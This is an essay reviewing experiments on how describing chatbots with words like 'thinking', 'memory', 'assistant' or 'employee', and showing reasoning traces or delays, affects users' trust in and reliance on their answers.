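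People can usually recall a few minutes later what they considered before deciding. Whether a model can still access its earlier reasoning depends on the product's settings. By default, OpenAI keeps earlier reasoning in later turns for the GPT-5.6 models but drops it for older models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, written for developers who run its downloadable model themselves, tells them to drop the reasoning once the model has given its final answer and the conversation moves on. If a user then asks why the model rejected an option, the model can use only the visible conversation to answer. It can still generate a reason, which may sound like a recollection.

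How people judge answers when they can see a trace is a matter for experiments.

### Conceptual borrowing and the intentional stance

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should use such words for software. Luciano Floridi and Anna Christina Nobre object to what they call "conceptual borrowing", the practice of taking terms from the sciences of the mind and applying them to AI. Murray Shanahan has raised similar worries. As Ferrario and colleagues summarise the case, it goes roughly like this:

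1. Something has to have certain cognitive faculties before its output can count as thinking, knowing or understanding.
2. Language models lack those faculties, even though engineers call parts of them "attention" and "memory".
3. So mental words credit these systems with qualities they don't have.

Ferrario and colleagues also claim that users who make such attributions come to place unwarranted trust in a chatbot's abilities. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) explains how this might happen. All metaphors are partial, but human metaphors for chatbots highlight the similarities and hide the differences, until some users forget that they are metaphors. The paper is a design proposal with no experiment. It cites cases of serious harm, including psychosis and suicide, but those cases involve whole relationships with chatbots, so we can't tell from them what a single word contributes.

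The second premise is controversial, but the question about trust doesn't depend on it. A pocket calculator doesn't understand arithmetic, yet people are right to trust its sums. And even if language models do think, users would still need to know how often that thinking goes wrong, since people think too and are often wrong.

The usual reply to the philosophers comes from Daniel Dennett, who called explaining behaviour through beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". On this view, mental words are justified when they help people predict what something will do. An example from So and colleagues is a bird that will fly away because it knows a cat is coming and is afraid of being eaten. People can make that prediction without a theory of bird brains. Similarly, a chess player will predict a program's moves far better by asking what it is trying to do than by trying to follow its code.

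Marks and colleagues make a modern version of this argument when they recommend human-like reasoning about the psychology of AI systems. If a chatbot generates the words of a character, asking what that character would do should be a good way to predict the chatbot's behavior. At least two of them know these systems firsthand because they work on them at Anthropic, though the company also has a commercial interest in people getting along with its Assistant.

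The case of Gemini and the novel is a useful test of the reply. Someone who thinks of Gemini as a well-read person would expect it to know whether it has read *The Fifth Season*, and would be misled. If they instead thought of it as generating the lines of a well-read character, they would correctly predict that it will say yes, because the character would. But the lawyers needed to know whether a statement was true, not just what a chatbot would say. The intentional stance can be excellent for predicting what Gemini will say and of little use for judging whether it is true, because a plausible character says plausible things even when they are false.

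Calibration depends on the second purpose. A user who has to decide whether to accept an answer already knows what the answer is.

### Uneven reliability

Mental words can also lead users to expect too little of present systems, although critics tend to assume that they lead users to expect too much. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest for university students, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof language Lean. Nobody expects this of an assistant in the ordinary sense, so a user who pictures a helpful junior clerk may never ask for the things the system does best.

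The same models make mistakes on questions that are easy for people. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 such questions, in groups of four closely related ones, and tested 18 models from leading AI companies on them. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%.

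Part of that drop is arithmetic. A slightly careless person who gets each of four questions right 97% of the time, with mistakes falling at random, will get all four right only about 89% of the time. The test also exaggerates how often users will meet such failures, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong in four tries, then chose ones where a failure would look absurd.

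Where the mistakes occur matters more for trust. A person's success on hard problems is good evidence that they can solve easy ones, and someone who can prove theorems can count mugs. Users who picture a human assistant will tend to reason the same way about these models, but the inference is unsafe and hard to correct by experience. Given several tries, the five best models could solve something in every group of questions, so a user who tests one of them with a single question will usually see it succeed.

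"Thinking" can mislead in a similar way. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A person who miscounts the mugs can look again more carefully and will probably get it right. A user who turns up the thinking setting for a question about a photograph may expect the same benefit, but will often wait longer for little improvement.

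Replacing "thinking" with "generating intermediate text" would give users a more accurate idea of the mechanism, but they still wouldn't know that the model is less reliable with pictures. The word "assistant" also covers all 18 models, even though the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it could do consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. For someone about to rely on a count of objects in a photograph, a note that this model sometimes miscounts would be more useful than any general name for what it is doing.

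## Experiments that change only how the system is described

If the word "assistant" makes people trust a chatbot's answers too much, it should do so even when the answers stay the same. Researchers can test this by giving groups different descriptions of the same system and comparing their responses. They have mostly found that the description changes how human-like or capable the system seems. The effects on trust are smaller, and human-like descriptions sometimes reduce it.

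### Expectation and disappointment

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) asked people to plan a trip with the help of what looked like a chatbot. Participants first read that the bot was modelled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant". A control group read no description. Other people had already rated the toddler and the teenager low in competence and the other two high. A customer-support worker, who did not know which description the participant had read, searched a small database of flights and hotels and typed the replies.

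Before the chat, people who had read a description of the bot as a toddler or a teenager rated its likely usability at 2.41 out of 5, against 3.10 for those who had read a description of it as an executive or a professional. After the chat, the order reversed, and people rated the bot at 4.02 in the low-competence roles and 3.58 in the high-competence ones. People who had started with low expectations were also more willing to keep using the bot (4.25 against 3.42).

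Two psychological theories make opposite predictions about how a grand description affects people's opinion of a bot. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so the description should improve their opinion. According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations, so the description should leave them disappointed. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that contrast theory is right about competence. But participants were more willing to cooperate with a bot whose role suggested warmth, and they wrote more to it.

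"Disappointment" may be too strong a word, though, because even the people who expected a professional rated the bot's usability higher after the chat than before it. They were just less pleasantly surprised than the others. The professional roles also barely raised expectations above those of the control group (2.99), so the differences in expectations came mostly from the roles that lowered them.

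The first study had 140 participants. A second, with another 120, suggests that the toddler role in particular mattered. Participants read a description of the bot as a toddler, a middle schooler, a young student, a recent graduate or a trained professional, or read no description. Willingness to keep using the bot was highest for the toddler, and the other four roles did not differ significantly from each other. People who expect a toddler's competence have good reason to be impressed by a sensible choice of flights, but companies are unlikely to market a chatbot that way. In a third study, 80 people who only read a description were much keener to try a bot with a high-competence role (2.95 against 1.50). Companies therefore have a reason to promise competence even if some users later feel let down.

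It would be a mistake to treat a modest label as a safeguard against over-trust. Khadpe and colleagues did not measure trust, and their results suggest that people want to use a system more when it has a modest label and then performs well. Their explanation also assumes that users notice how well the system performs, which is easier with a hotel booking than with a convincing wrong answer.

### Human-like verbs in product descriptions

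Khadpe and colleagues changed the role that the system was supposed to resemble. Inie and colleagues mostly changed verbs and nouns. They sorted human-like wording into four categories and wrote a plainer alternative for each phrase:

- **Cognition:** a restaurant app "understands" your preferences, or "creates a model of" them.
- **Agency:** a naval drone "autonomously patrols" waterways, or "is positioned over" them.
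- **Biological metaphors:** a program for lawyers has a "digital brain", or "algorithms".
- **Communication:** a language tutor will "speak back to you", or "output speech to you".

They then wrote short pitches for eight pairs of fictitious products, such as two drones or two health-screening tools. In each pair, one product, picked at random, got a human-like pitch and the other got a plain one. Across two studies, 954 participants had to choose one product from each pair. Some were asked which product they would be more likely to trust for themselves, some were asked which they thought would give its users better output, and some were asked both.

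Some products are more appealing than others whatever the wording, but because the pitches are assigned at random, a popular product gets the human-like pitch only about half the time. So if the wording makes no difference, about half of all choices should go to the product with the human-like pitch.

Of 4,985 choices about personal trust, 2,544 (51%) went to the human-like pitch, which is not a statistically significant difference from half. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 49.6% to 52.4%, though this treats the choices as independent when each person made several. The result for better output was almost identical. A large average effect is therefore very unlikely, at least for pitches like these.

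Words of cognition are the most relevant category, because they include "thinking" and "remembering". In the first study they seemed to increase trust, with the human-like pitch getting 56.5% of the choices about personal trust. But each category had appeared with only two pairs of products, so Inie and colleagues ran a second study with the categories moved to different products. The table shows the share of personal-trust choices that went to the human-like pitch.

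| Products | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation apps and personal assistants | Cognition: 56.5% | Agency: 55.0% |
| Self-driving vehicles and drones | Agency: 47.3% | Biological: 49.2% |
| Legal programs and health screening | Biological: 47.6% | Communication: 51.1% |
| Tutors and shopping apps | Communication: 51.6% | Cognition: 49.8% |

People still preferred the recommendation apps and personal assistants when the cognitive language was moved to other products. Tutors and shopping apps gained nothing from that language. Across the two studies combined, a small but significant majority of preferences still favored cognitive language, which Inie and colleagues attribute to the strong result in the first study.

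People may have preferred the human-like pitches for these products because the plain versions were hard to read, though that doesn't explain why they had no such preference for other products with equally stiff plain pitches. In the first study, the plain pitch for an email app called Cameron replaced "machine learning" with "machine conditioning", a phrase few readers will have seen before. Human-like descriptions are often in ordinary English, and people may trust a product more when they understand what it does.

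Human-like wording can also put people off. In the first study, people choosing between two drones picked the one described in human-like terms only 43% of the time. In one such description, the drone would "seek out enemy targets", whereas in the plain version its outputs helped someone identify them. People might well want a restaurant app, but not a weapon, to take the initiative.

These results cannot isolate the effect of any single word. The restaurant app "remembers" your ratings in one pitch and "stores" them in the other, which is close to the choice that designers of a chat product face, but the two pitches also differ in their use of "understands", "knows", "predict" and "figures out". The plain pitches also kept some human-like wording, because Inie and colleagues removed only one category of it at a time. The self-driving truck, for example, "never gets tired or distracted" in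 both versions.

A forced choice also can't measure how much participants trust either product. Many said they distrusted both and had picked the one they distrusted less. One participant preferred the restaurant app to an automated stockbroker because a mistake about dinner would matter less.

Plain wording also led to some misplaced trust. One participant chose a legal program because they thought it didn't use neural networks and so was probably more accurate. The program did use them, but the plain pitch called them "weighted networks".

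### Machines, tools and companions

A short pitch might not be enough to change people's minds about a technology they already know. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos about language models, each under five minutes long, based on Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour. The machine video explained how the models generate text, the tool video explained what tasks they suit, and the companion video presented them as social partners with intentions. All three had the same introduction, conclusion, narrator and animation style.

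In November 2024, 470 American adults without expertise in AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities. The companion group's ratings averaged 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. Its ratings were higher for cognitive capacities such as remembering things (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for physical ones such as feeling tired. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers were also drawing conclusions about capacities it had not mentioned.

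The companion group reported the least trust in the outputs of language models, averaging 4.31 out of 7. The tool group averaged 4.77, and the other two groups fell in between. If seeing a system as human-like led directly to trusting it, the companion group should have reported the most trust.

The videos differed in information as well as in metaphor, so I'm cautious about concluding that the word "tool" makes people trust AI. The tool video described what language models are good for, which is a reason to trust them for those things. Its viewers also felt more confident about getting a model to do what they wanted.

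The second study came closer to measuring over-trust. In August 2025, 604 new participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. For each question they saw a response from a fictitious language model called Theta. Four of the eight responses gave the right answer. Two of the right responses and two of the wrong ones contradicted themselves, for instance by answering yes to the diving question and then mentioning a complete ban on diving in the area.

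Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. The averages ranged from 74.4% in the tool group to 76.6% in the companion group, and the differences were not significant. The tool presentation had produced the most trust in the first study but went with the lowest agreement in the second, though that could be due to chance. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two studies had different participants and Chen and colleagues did not report trust ratings alongside the answers in the second.

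Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They agreed with Theta 71% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. On those figures they would have got about 45% of the questions right, slightly worse than if they had tossed a coin. Chen and colleagues had picked questions that few people could answer, and suspect that many participants already believed the wrong answer. (Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance for the same reason. On a question with two answers, someone who ignores Theta and guesses will agree with it half the time.)

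People were more careful when a language model contradicted itself, agreeing with 62% of the inconsistent responses compared with 85% of the consistent ones. The machine video strengthened this effect. Its viewers agreed with 57% of the inconsistent responses and 87% of the consistent ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines might help people stay vigilant.

That seems plausible, but half of the inconsistent responses gave the right answer, so people who rejected more of them were not necessarily rejecting more mistakes. In ordinary use, contradictions probably accompany mistakes more often than this, so rejecting inconsistent responses would help, though it would not protect people from wrong answers that are consistent. The main analysis also didn't test whether any of the videos changed agreement with wrong answers specifically, which would have been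 the most direct measure of over-reliance.

The videos' influence on beliefs seemed to weaken with use. Among people who watched the companion video, those who had then worked through the questions with Theta rated the cognitive capacities of language models lower (5.41) than those who had not yet seen the questions (5.83). Something similar happened in the tool group. Half of Theta's responses contradicted themselves, far more than users of a real product would see, so ordinary use might not have the same effect.

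### Chatbots that promise to remember

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) tested the effects of a chatbot's claims about its own memory. They had 127 people in the United States chat with it twice, about a day apart. For one group it was a "friendly stranger" that would not remember the conversation, and for the other it was a "friendly companion" that would remember and get to know them. One chat was about hobbies and the other about loneliness, in random order, and both groups were asked the same questions.

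People who had to talk about loneliness in the first chat felt more comfortable with the stranger (nearly 6 out of 7) than with the companion (5.2). When loneliness came up in the second chat, after an easy conversation about books and music, comfort no longer differed significantly, and people enjoyed talking to the companion more. Some participants said the first chat had helped them open up.

The companion version also displayed the earlier conversation above the second one, so the two versions differed in more than words. But the difference in comfort appeared in the first chat, when there was no earlier conversation to display. That difference must have come from how the chatbot presented itself, although the experiment can't separate the effect of "remember" from that of "companion".

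The comfort ratings measure a different kind of trust from the one in Chen's experiment. Participants were deciding whether it was safe to tell the chatbot something, while a user who asks about a sore throat is deciding whether to believe the answer. People can easily have one kind of trust without the other. For example, someone might confide in a forgetful stranger but ignore the stranger's advice. This chatbot only asked questions and acknowledged the replies, so participants had no advice to accept or reject.

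Even so, the experiment contains a small case of misplaced trust. Some people felt at ease because the stranger "won't remember", but that claim about the chatbot did not hold for the system as a whole. The researchers logged both groups' messages to fix technical problems and count words, though they did not read them. The promise of forgetting made people more comfortable than the facts warranted, but neither the length of their replies nor their self-rated honesty differed significantly between the groups.

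Showing users that a chatbot remembers has different effects from promising that it will. *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023) reports a study in which 169 people, recruited through university notices, talked to a chatbot once a week for three weeks about flossing their teeth. One version referred only vaguely to the previous week, one quoted the user's earlier words exactly, and one paraphrased them. The versions differed in what the system did as well as how it came across, so the study isn't a pure test of wording.

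Participants found the chatbots that quoted or paraphrased them more intelligent and more engaging. Exact quotation also made them more worried that the chatbot was collecting too much information, although privacy concerns were low overall. The paraphrasing involved very little intelligence. The software matched each reply to one of a fixed set of meanings and used a sentence the researchers had written in advance for that meaning. For example, a user who had mentioned gum disease would later read that flossing helps prevent it.

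The word "memory" may therefore matter less than a product mentioning something the user said last month. Such a mention is good evidence that the product saved that detail, weak evidence that it saved other details, and almost no evidence that its advice is sound.

### Job titles for software

No experiment seems to have presented the same right and wrong answers under the name "assistant" and under a plainer name such as "text generator". Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people would expect an "administrative assistant" to know their calendar but not to know any recipes, but they offered this as an illustration and did not test it. Their "trained professional travel assistant" combined "assistant" with two words that suggest competence. The evidence on labels therefore comes from related words.

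In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) compared ten terms for systems that make or support decisions, including "algorithm", "robot", "computer program" and "decision support system". The choice of term changed how complex the system seemed, among other things. In a second experiment with 622 people, they described a system that assigned maintenance jobs in a factory or graded the calls of customer-service workers, and varied only what they called it. The term affected how much participants trusted the system to do the task well.

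These effects are probably larger than any a label could have in a chat product. Participants never saw the system produce anything, so they had little besides the term to judge it by. Someone who has used ChatGPT for a year can also judge it by the thousands of answers it has given them.

More human-like labels don't always make people view AI more favourably. In Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, the researcher Valenzuela reports finding that consumers react much more negatively to labels that suggest a body, such as "robot", than to other names for AI.

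A role may also change what people want from a system without changing how reliable they think it is. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) asked 148 students to imagine messaging a "coach" bot or a "friend" bot about a personal problem. The students wanted friendliness, humour and a human touch especially from the friend, and valued good listening in both. But the study described the friend as warm and the coach as structured, so the students may partly have been repeating the description. It measured trust in AI as a trait of the students and did not test whether either role raised it.

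*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines how presenting AI as an "employee" affects oversight. Of the experiments in this section, it comes closest to testing how a job title affects people's oversight of actual mistakes. In a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey reported by Fortune (2026), nearly a third of managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union presented AI as a teammate or an employee.

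Bedard (2026), a member of the team, had registered the design in advance in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*. Managers in human resources or finance would each review five documents containing planted errors. Some would read that an AI tool had produced the drafts, others that a human employee they supervised had, and others that the author was "ALEX-3, an AI employee" they supervised. Every group would see the same drafts and errors. This design measures over-reliance directly, because a manager who misses a planted error has accepted a wrong answer.

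HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that describing AI as an employee rather than a tool made hardly any difference for most managers. The exception was the roughly 23% whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts. In that group, managers who read about an AI employee found about 16% fewer errors than those who read about an AI tool. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) puts the drop at 18% in a study of more than 1,200 managers, but does not mention that most of them were barely affected.

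The omission matters a great deal. If about 1,200 managers took part, the affected group had fewer than 300 people, divided between three labels. Researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find one with a striking result. Managers were also not randomly assigned to this subgroup, and firms that put software on their organisation charts are presumably unusual in other ways. The effect may be real, perhaps because the label means something to people whose employers take it seriously, but confirming it would require a second experiment designed to test for it.

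Even if the effect is real, trust may not explain it. The managers in this group also asked for more second reviews and assigned more of the responsibility to the AI, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Wiles compared it to naming a spreadsheet Steve and then starting to think that Steve might have made the mistake. A manager who thinks this way can check less without believing the work is better. Managers checked most carefully when they believed a human had written the drafts. If human-likeness by itself made people lower their guard, the human label should have led to the least careful checking of the three.

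### Ratings, decisions and the size of the effect

A clear difference in trust ratings does not always change people's decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants judged AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but those who talked to an AI made much the same decisions about donating money as those who talked to a human or to nobody. The experiment compared real advisers, not labels, and the AI and human advisers recommended almost identical amounts, which makes the similar donations less surprising. Still, advice from the more trusted source did not move people further from what they would have done without advice.

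These experiments could have missed a small effect on how often people accept wrong answers. Suppose that people accept 75% of wrong answers from a "text generator" and 80% of the same answers from an "assistant". To have a good chance (80%) of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 1,100 people in each group if each person judged one answer. They would need fewer if each person judged several, but four answers each would not cut the number to a quarter, because one person's judgments tend to be similar. Chen and colleagues had about 150 people in each group and four wrong answers per person. They could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points, which would matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

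These experiments also involved only brief exposure, which could bias the results in either direction. Participants read a sentence or watched a video and gave their opinions within minutes, while users of a chat product may see "Thinking" and "Memory" every day for years. Repetition might slowly build up a belief that one video can't, or it might make people stop noticing the metaphor, as happened with computer folders. Chen and colleagues found that people in August 2025 credited language models with slightly less cognitive ability than people had nine months earlier, even though the models had improved. Familiarity may explain the drop, but the two samples were different people and nobody followed individual users over time.

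These experiments also provide very little evidence about languages other than English. Khadpe and colleagues and Chen and colleagues recruited only in the United States, and Langer and colleagues recruited native English speakers, mostly in Britain. For the experiment with the stranger and the companion, Cox and colleagues deliberately recruited only Americans, because culture affects how much people disclose about themselves. Culture could also affect what people think of a chatbot that promises to remember.

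## Experiments on visible thinking and waiting time

When a chat product displays "Thinking", users also have to wait for the answer, usually see an animation, and can often read text that resembles reasoning. Experiments suggest that this text, and the way an answer appears, can change people's opinion of the answer and sometimes whether they accept it. The evidence about waiting is weaker, and nobody seems to have tested the word "thinking" by itself.

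### A five-second thinking pane

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, asked 234 adults in the United States to tell a chatbot about two problems: a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had upset them. Two of the three groups saw a "thinking" pane with an animation for five seconds before the chatbot's suggestion appeared. The pane's text was about expertise for one group and emotional support for the other. The third group got a suggestion without the pane or the wait.

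The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a sentence or two about the chatbot's values and intentions for the pane, rather than showing a reasoning trace. They instructed it not to describe the reply itself. They then used the same prompt to generate the suggestions in all three groups. For one participant who felt guilty about spending too little time with their parents, the pane displayed a promise of guidance that relied on "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The chatbot then suggested setting aside regular time each week for calls or visits.

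The average score for "understanding and trust" was 71.6 out of 100 with the expertise text, 65.4 with the emotional text and 61.7 without a pane. The difference between the emotional text and no pane was not significant, but the emotional text made the chatbot seem warmer (4.71 out of 7, against 4.01 without a pane) and more empathetic. Rated competence was 5.58 with the expertise text and 5.19 without a pane, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

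Ten points is a fairly large difference for five seconds of text, but it may not be mainly a difference in trust. Participants rated four statements for this score, one about trusting the chatbot and three about whether it had understood their goals, needs and intentions. In the example above, the text in the pane mentioned the relationship and the guilt, so the participant could have felt better understood without trusting the advice any more.

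If trust did rise, better suggestions don't explain it, since all the suggestions came from the same prompt. But this doesn't quite demonstrate over-trust, because the people who saw no pane might have trusted a sensible suggestion too little, and Cox and colleagues did not assess the advice or record whether anyone followed it.

Participants' comments suggest that the scores were higher partly because many thought the pane meant the chatbot was working hard on their problem. One wrote that "it was really processing before responding which gave me confidence". Several people in the group without a pane complained of generic answers, and one thought the AI had made minimal effort. But one participant who saw the pane expected a strategic, personalised response, got a basic one, and was disappointed because "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Khadpe and colleagues found similar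 disappointment when they described a chatbot as a professional.

### Inferring quality from effort

The effort heuristic is psychologists' term for the habit of judging quality by apparent effort. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes earlier research in which people rated a poem or painting more highly if they believed it had taken longer to make. On simulated travel sites, users valued the service more when they could watch a display of the search in progress than when identical results appeared at once.

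People can also take slowness in a computer as a sign of lower quality. In another experiment they describe, people considered slow predictions from an algorithm less accurate and relied on them less. Participants thought that prediction was easy for an algorithm, so they didn't think extra effort made its predictions better. Users might therefore take a long wait for a chatbot's answer as a sign of either careful work or a poor system.

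Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested waiting time without any "thinking" label in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. They gave 240 regular users of AI assistants in the United States three tasks to do with a chatbot. Some had creative tasks, such as writing a slogan or the missing middle of an article. Others had to give advice, for instance to a coworker who couldn't focus at home. Depending on the group, participants saw only a pulsing cursor for 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of each reply appeared. The rest of the text appeared at the same speed for everyone.

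People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as slightly less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the replies as less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44). The groups did not differ significantly in trust or in their ratings of clarity, relevance, how well the chatbot seemed to understand the task, or whether its replies met expectations. The wait did not change how frustrating people found the work or how many prompts they sent.

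A third of a point on a seven-point scale is a small effect. Tan and colleagues also compared many ratings, which makes chance results more likely, so the effect on usefulness (p = 0.028) could be due to chance. NYU Tandon's article about the study, *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, quotes Tan as saying that "timing actually shapes how intelligence is perceived", but participants did not rate intelligence. The tasks had no right or wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether a delay makes people accept mistakes.

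The comments are more useful for understanding the word "thinking". Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, although nothing on the screen indicated this. Another 45% said the delay made little or no difference to them, and 14% suspected a technical problem, such as a bad connection.

### Watching an answer appear

Chen, Zhu and Zheng studied response speed in ordinary use with data from compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models, compare the answers and can vote for one. In the spring of 2026, if a model had already answered the same question for somebody else, the site decided at random whether to generate a new answer or reuse an old one. The developers meant the reused answers to appear gradually, like new ones. But because of the way the server handled the two answers, a reused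 one typically filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds, while a new one took 4.3 seconds.

Visitors strongly preferred answers that appeared gradually to answers that appeared at once. Among the 265 texts that received votes in both forms, not counting ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors were also 7 percentage points more likely to call a text incorrect when it appeared at once.

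Among answers that appeared gradually, slow ones did not beat faster ones, which suggests that people don't reward a chatbot for taking its time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng used days when busy servers had slowed some models down to estimate that doubling the time an answer took would change its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. They also estimated that the longer wait would make visitors slightly less likely to ask a second question. In a separate collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations, people were also less likely to continue after a slow reply.

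So visitors seem to have favored answers because the text appeared gradually, not because the wait was longer. They may have taken the gradual text as a sign of effort or found it easier to read. The site's data can't distinguish these explanations, and the votes don't show whether people believed an answer.

This result suggests that deliberate delays are a poor idea. It doesn't contradict the laboratory experiment, in which the delay came before the first word.

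Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately slow some replies, but warn that artificial delays can deceive users. If a company copied the laboratory's nine-second wait, its assistant might seem slightly more thoughtful, and users might ask fewer follow-up questions. Any extra trust would be unwarranted, because the answers would be no better.

### Reasoning traces and wrong answers

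Palod and colleagues tested whether visible reasoning leads people to accept wrong answers. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, in five groups of 25. Each participant judged eight answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. DeepSeek's R1 model generated the answers, and the researchers chose four right and four wrong ones. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. They earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

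One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. A different DeepSeek model wrote these arguments afterwards.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as follows:

False trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

On this measure, false trust was lower among people who saw the traces (41.9%) than among those who saw only the answers (47.3%), although Palod and colleagues describe traces as increasing it. They suggest that the figure for answers alone was high because participants knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. But participants in the other groups had similar backgrounds, so the comparison still favours the traces.

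The measure also has a weakness, because it falls whenever people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones. The two acceptance rates needed for calibration are more informative and can be calculated from other figures in the paper. Palod and colleagues report the share of right answers that people accepted (R) and the share of accepted answers that were right (P). Since half the answers were right, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is R × (1 − P) ÷ P. For the traces, that is 76.0% × 42.1 ÷ 57.9, or about 55%.

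| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.9% | 53.4% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 55.3% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

(The paper also gives acceptance rates directly, and they differ slightly. In that version, people accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with a trace and 54.2% without one.)

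Seeing a trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2. People who saw traces were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw only the answers, and their judgments were correct as often as those of people who saw arguments for and against. These results conflict with Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative", because traces that were only persuasive should raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount.

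The for-and-against group accepted both wrong and right answers less often than people who saw traces, by about 8 percentage points in each case. Which format is better depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious a mistake would be. If the AI is right 90 times out of 100 and the acceptance rates stay the same, people who see traces would accept about 68 right answers and between 5 and 6 wrong ones, while people who see both arguments would accept about 61 right answers and between 4 and 5 wrong ones. Traces would probably be the better choice for homework, but for drug doses, avoiding more wrong answers might justify showing both arguments, even though users would also reject more right ones.

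These results are tentative, because each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, and the paper reports no significance tests for them. A rough calculation that treats the judgments as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 28 points for the rise in acceptance of right answers, so traces probably do make people accept more of them. For wrong answers, the interval runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 16, so traces could help, harm or make no difference. The benefit of showing arguments for and against is just as uncertain, since the fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 53% to 47% could also be due to chance.

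When participants rated a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgments were correct. A trace that looks bad may therefore be a useful warning to people who can't solve the problem themselves. But participants rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have decided that an answer was wrong first and then called its trace unhelpful.

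The summaries, which are closer to what commercial products show, had very little effect. People who saw them accepted right answers 4 points more often and wrong ones 1 point less often than people who saw only the answers. Both differences are far too small for this experiment to distinguish from zero.

In a larger study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with replies from a fictitious language model. When a reply included an explanation with supporting details, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. When it included links to sources, they relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones. They also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained contradictions.

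The study doesn't settle the dispute about traces, because these explanations were ordinary parts of a reply. It does suggest that text is most useful when it gives people something to check or a visible reason for doubt. Arguments against an answer might help in the same way.

### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

A reasoning trace can only warn people about a mistake if they notice the flaw in it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 people and 400 moral scenarios, each a picture with a short text. Each participant saw one scenario, a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and a chain of reasoning for that verdict. Some chains were sound, and the researchers had altered the others to leave out an important step, contradict themselves or include an invented detail. They also varied the tone, with words such as "might" and "perhaps"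 in some chains and "definitely" and "without doubt" in others.

Participants then judged whether the reasoning contained an error. They reported one in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains. Missing steps are hard to spot because readers have to notice something that isn't on the page. They were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in reasoning from six current models.

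People who noticed an error in the reasoning trusted the system much less, rating it 1.99 out of 7 on average. Those who missed an error rated it 3.12, almost as high as people who had read sound reasoning (3.23). Participants therefore lowered their trust when they saw a flaw, but many did not see it.

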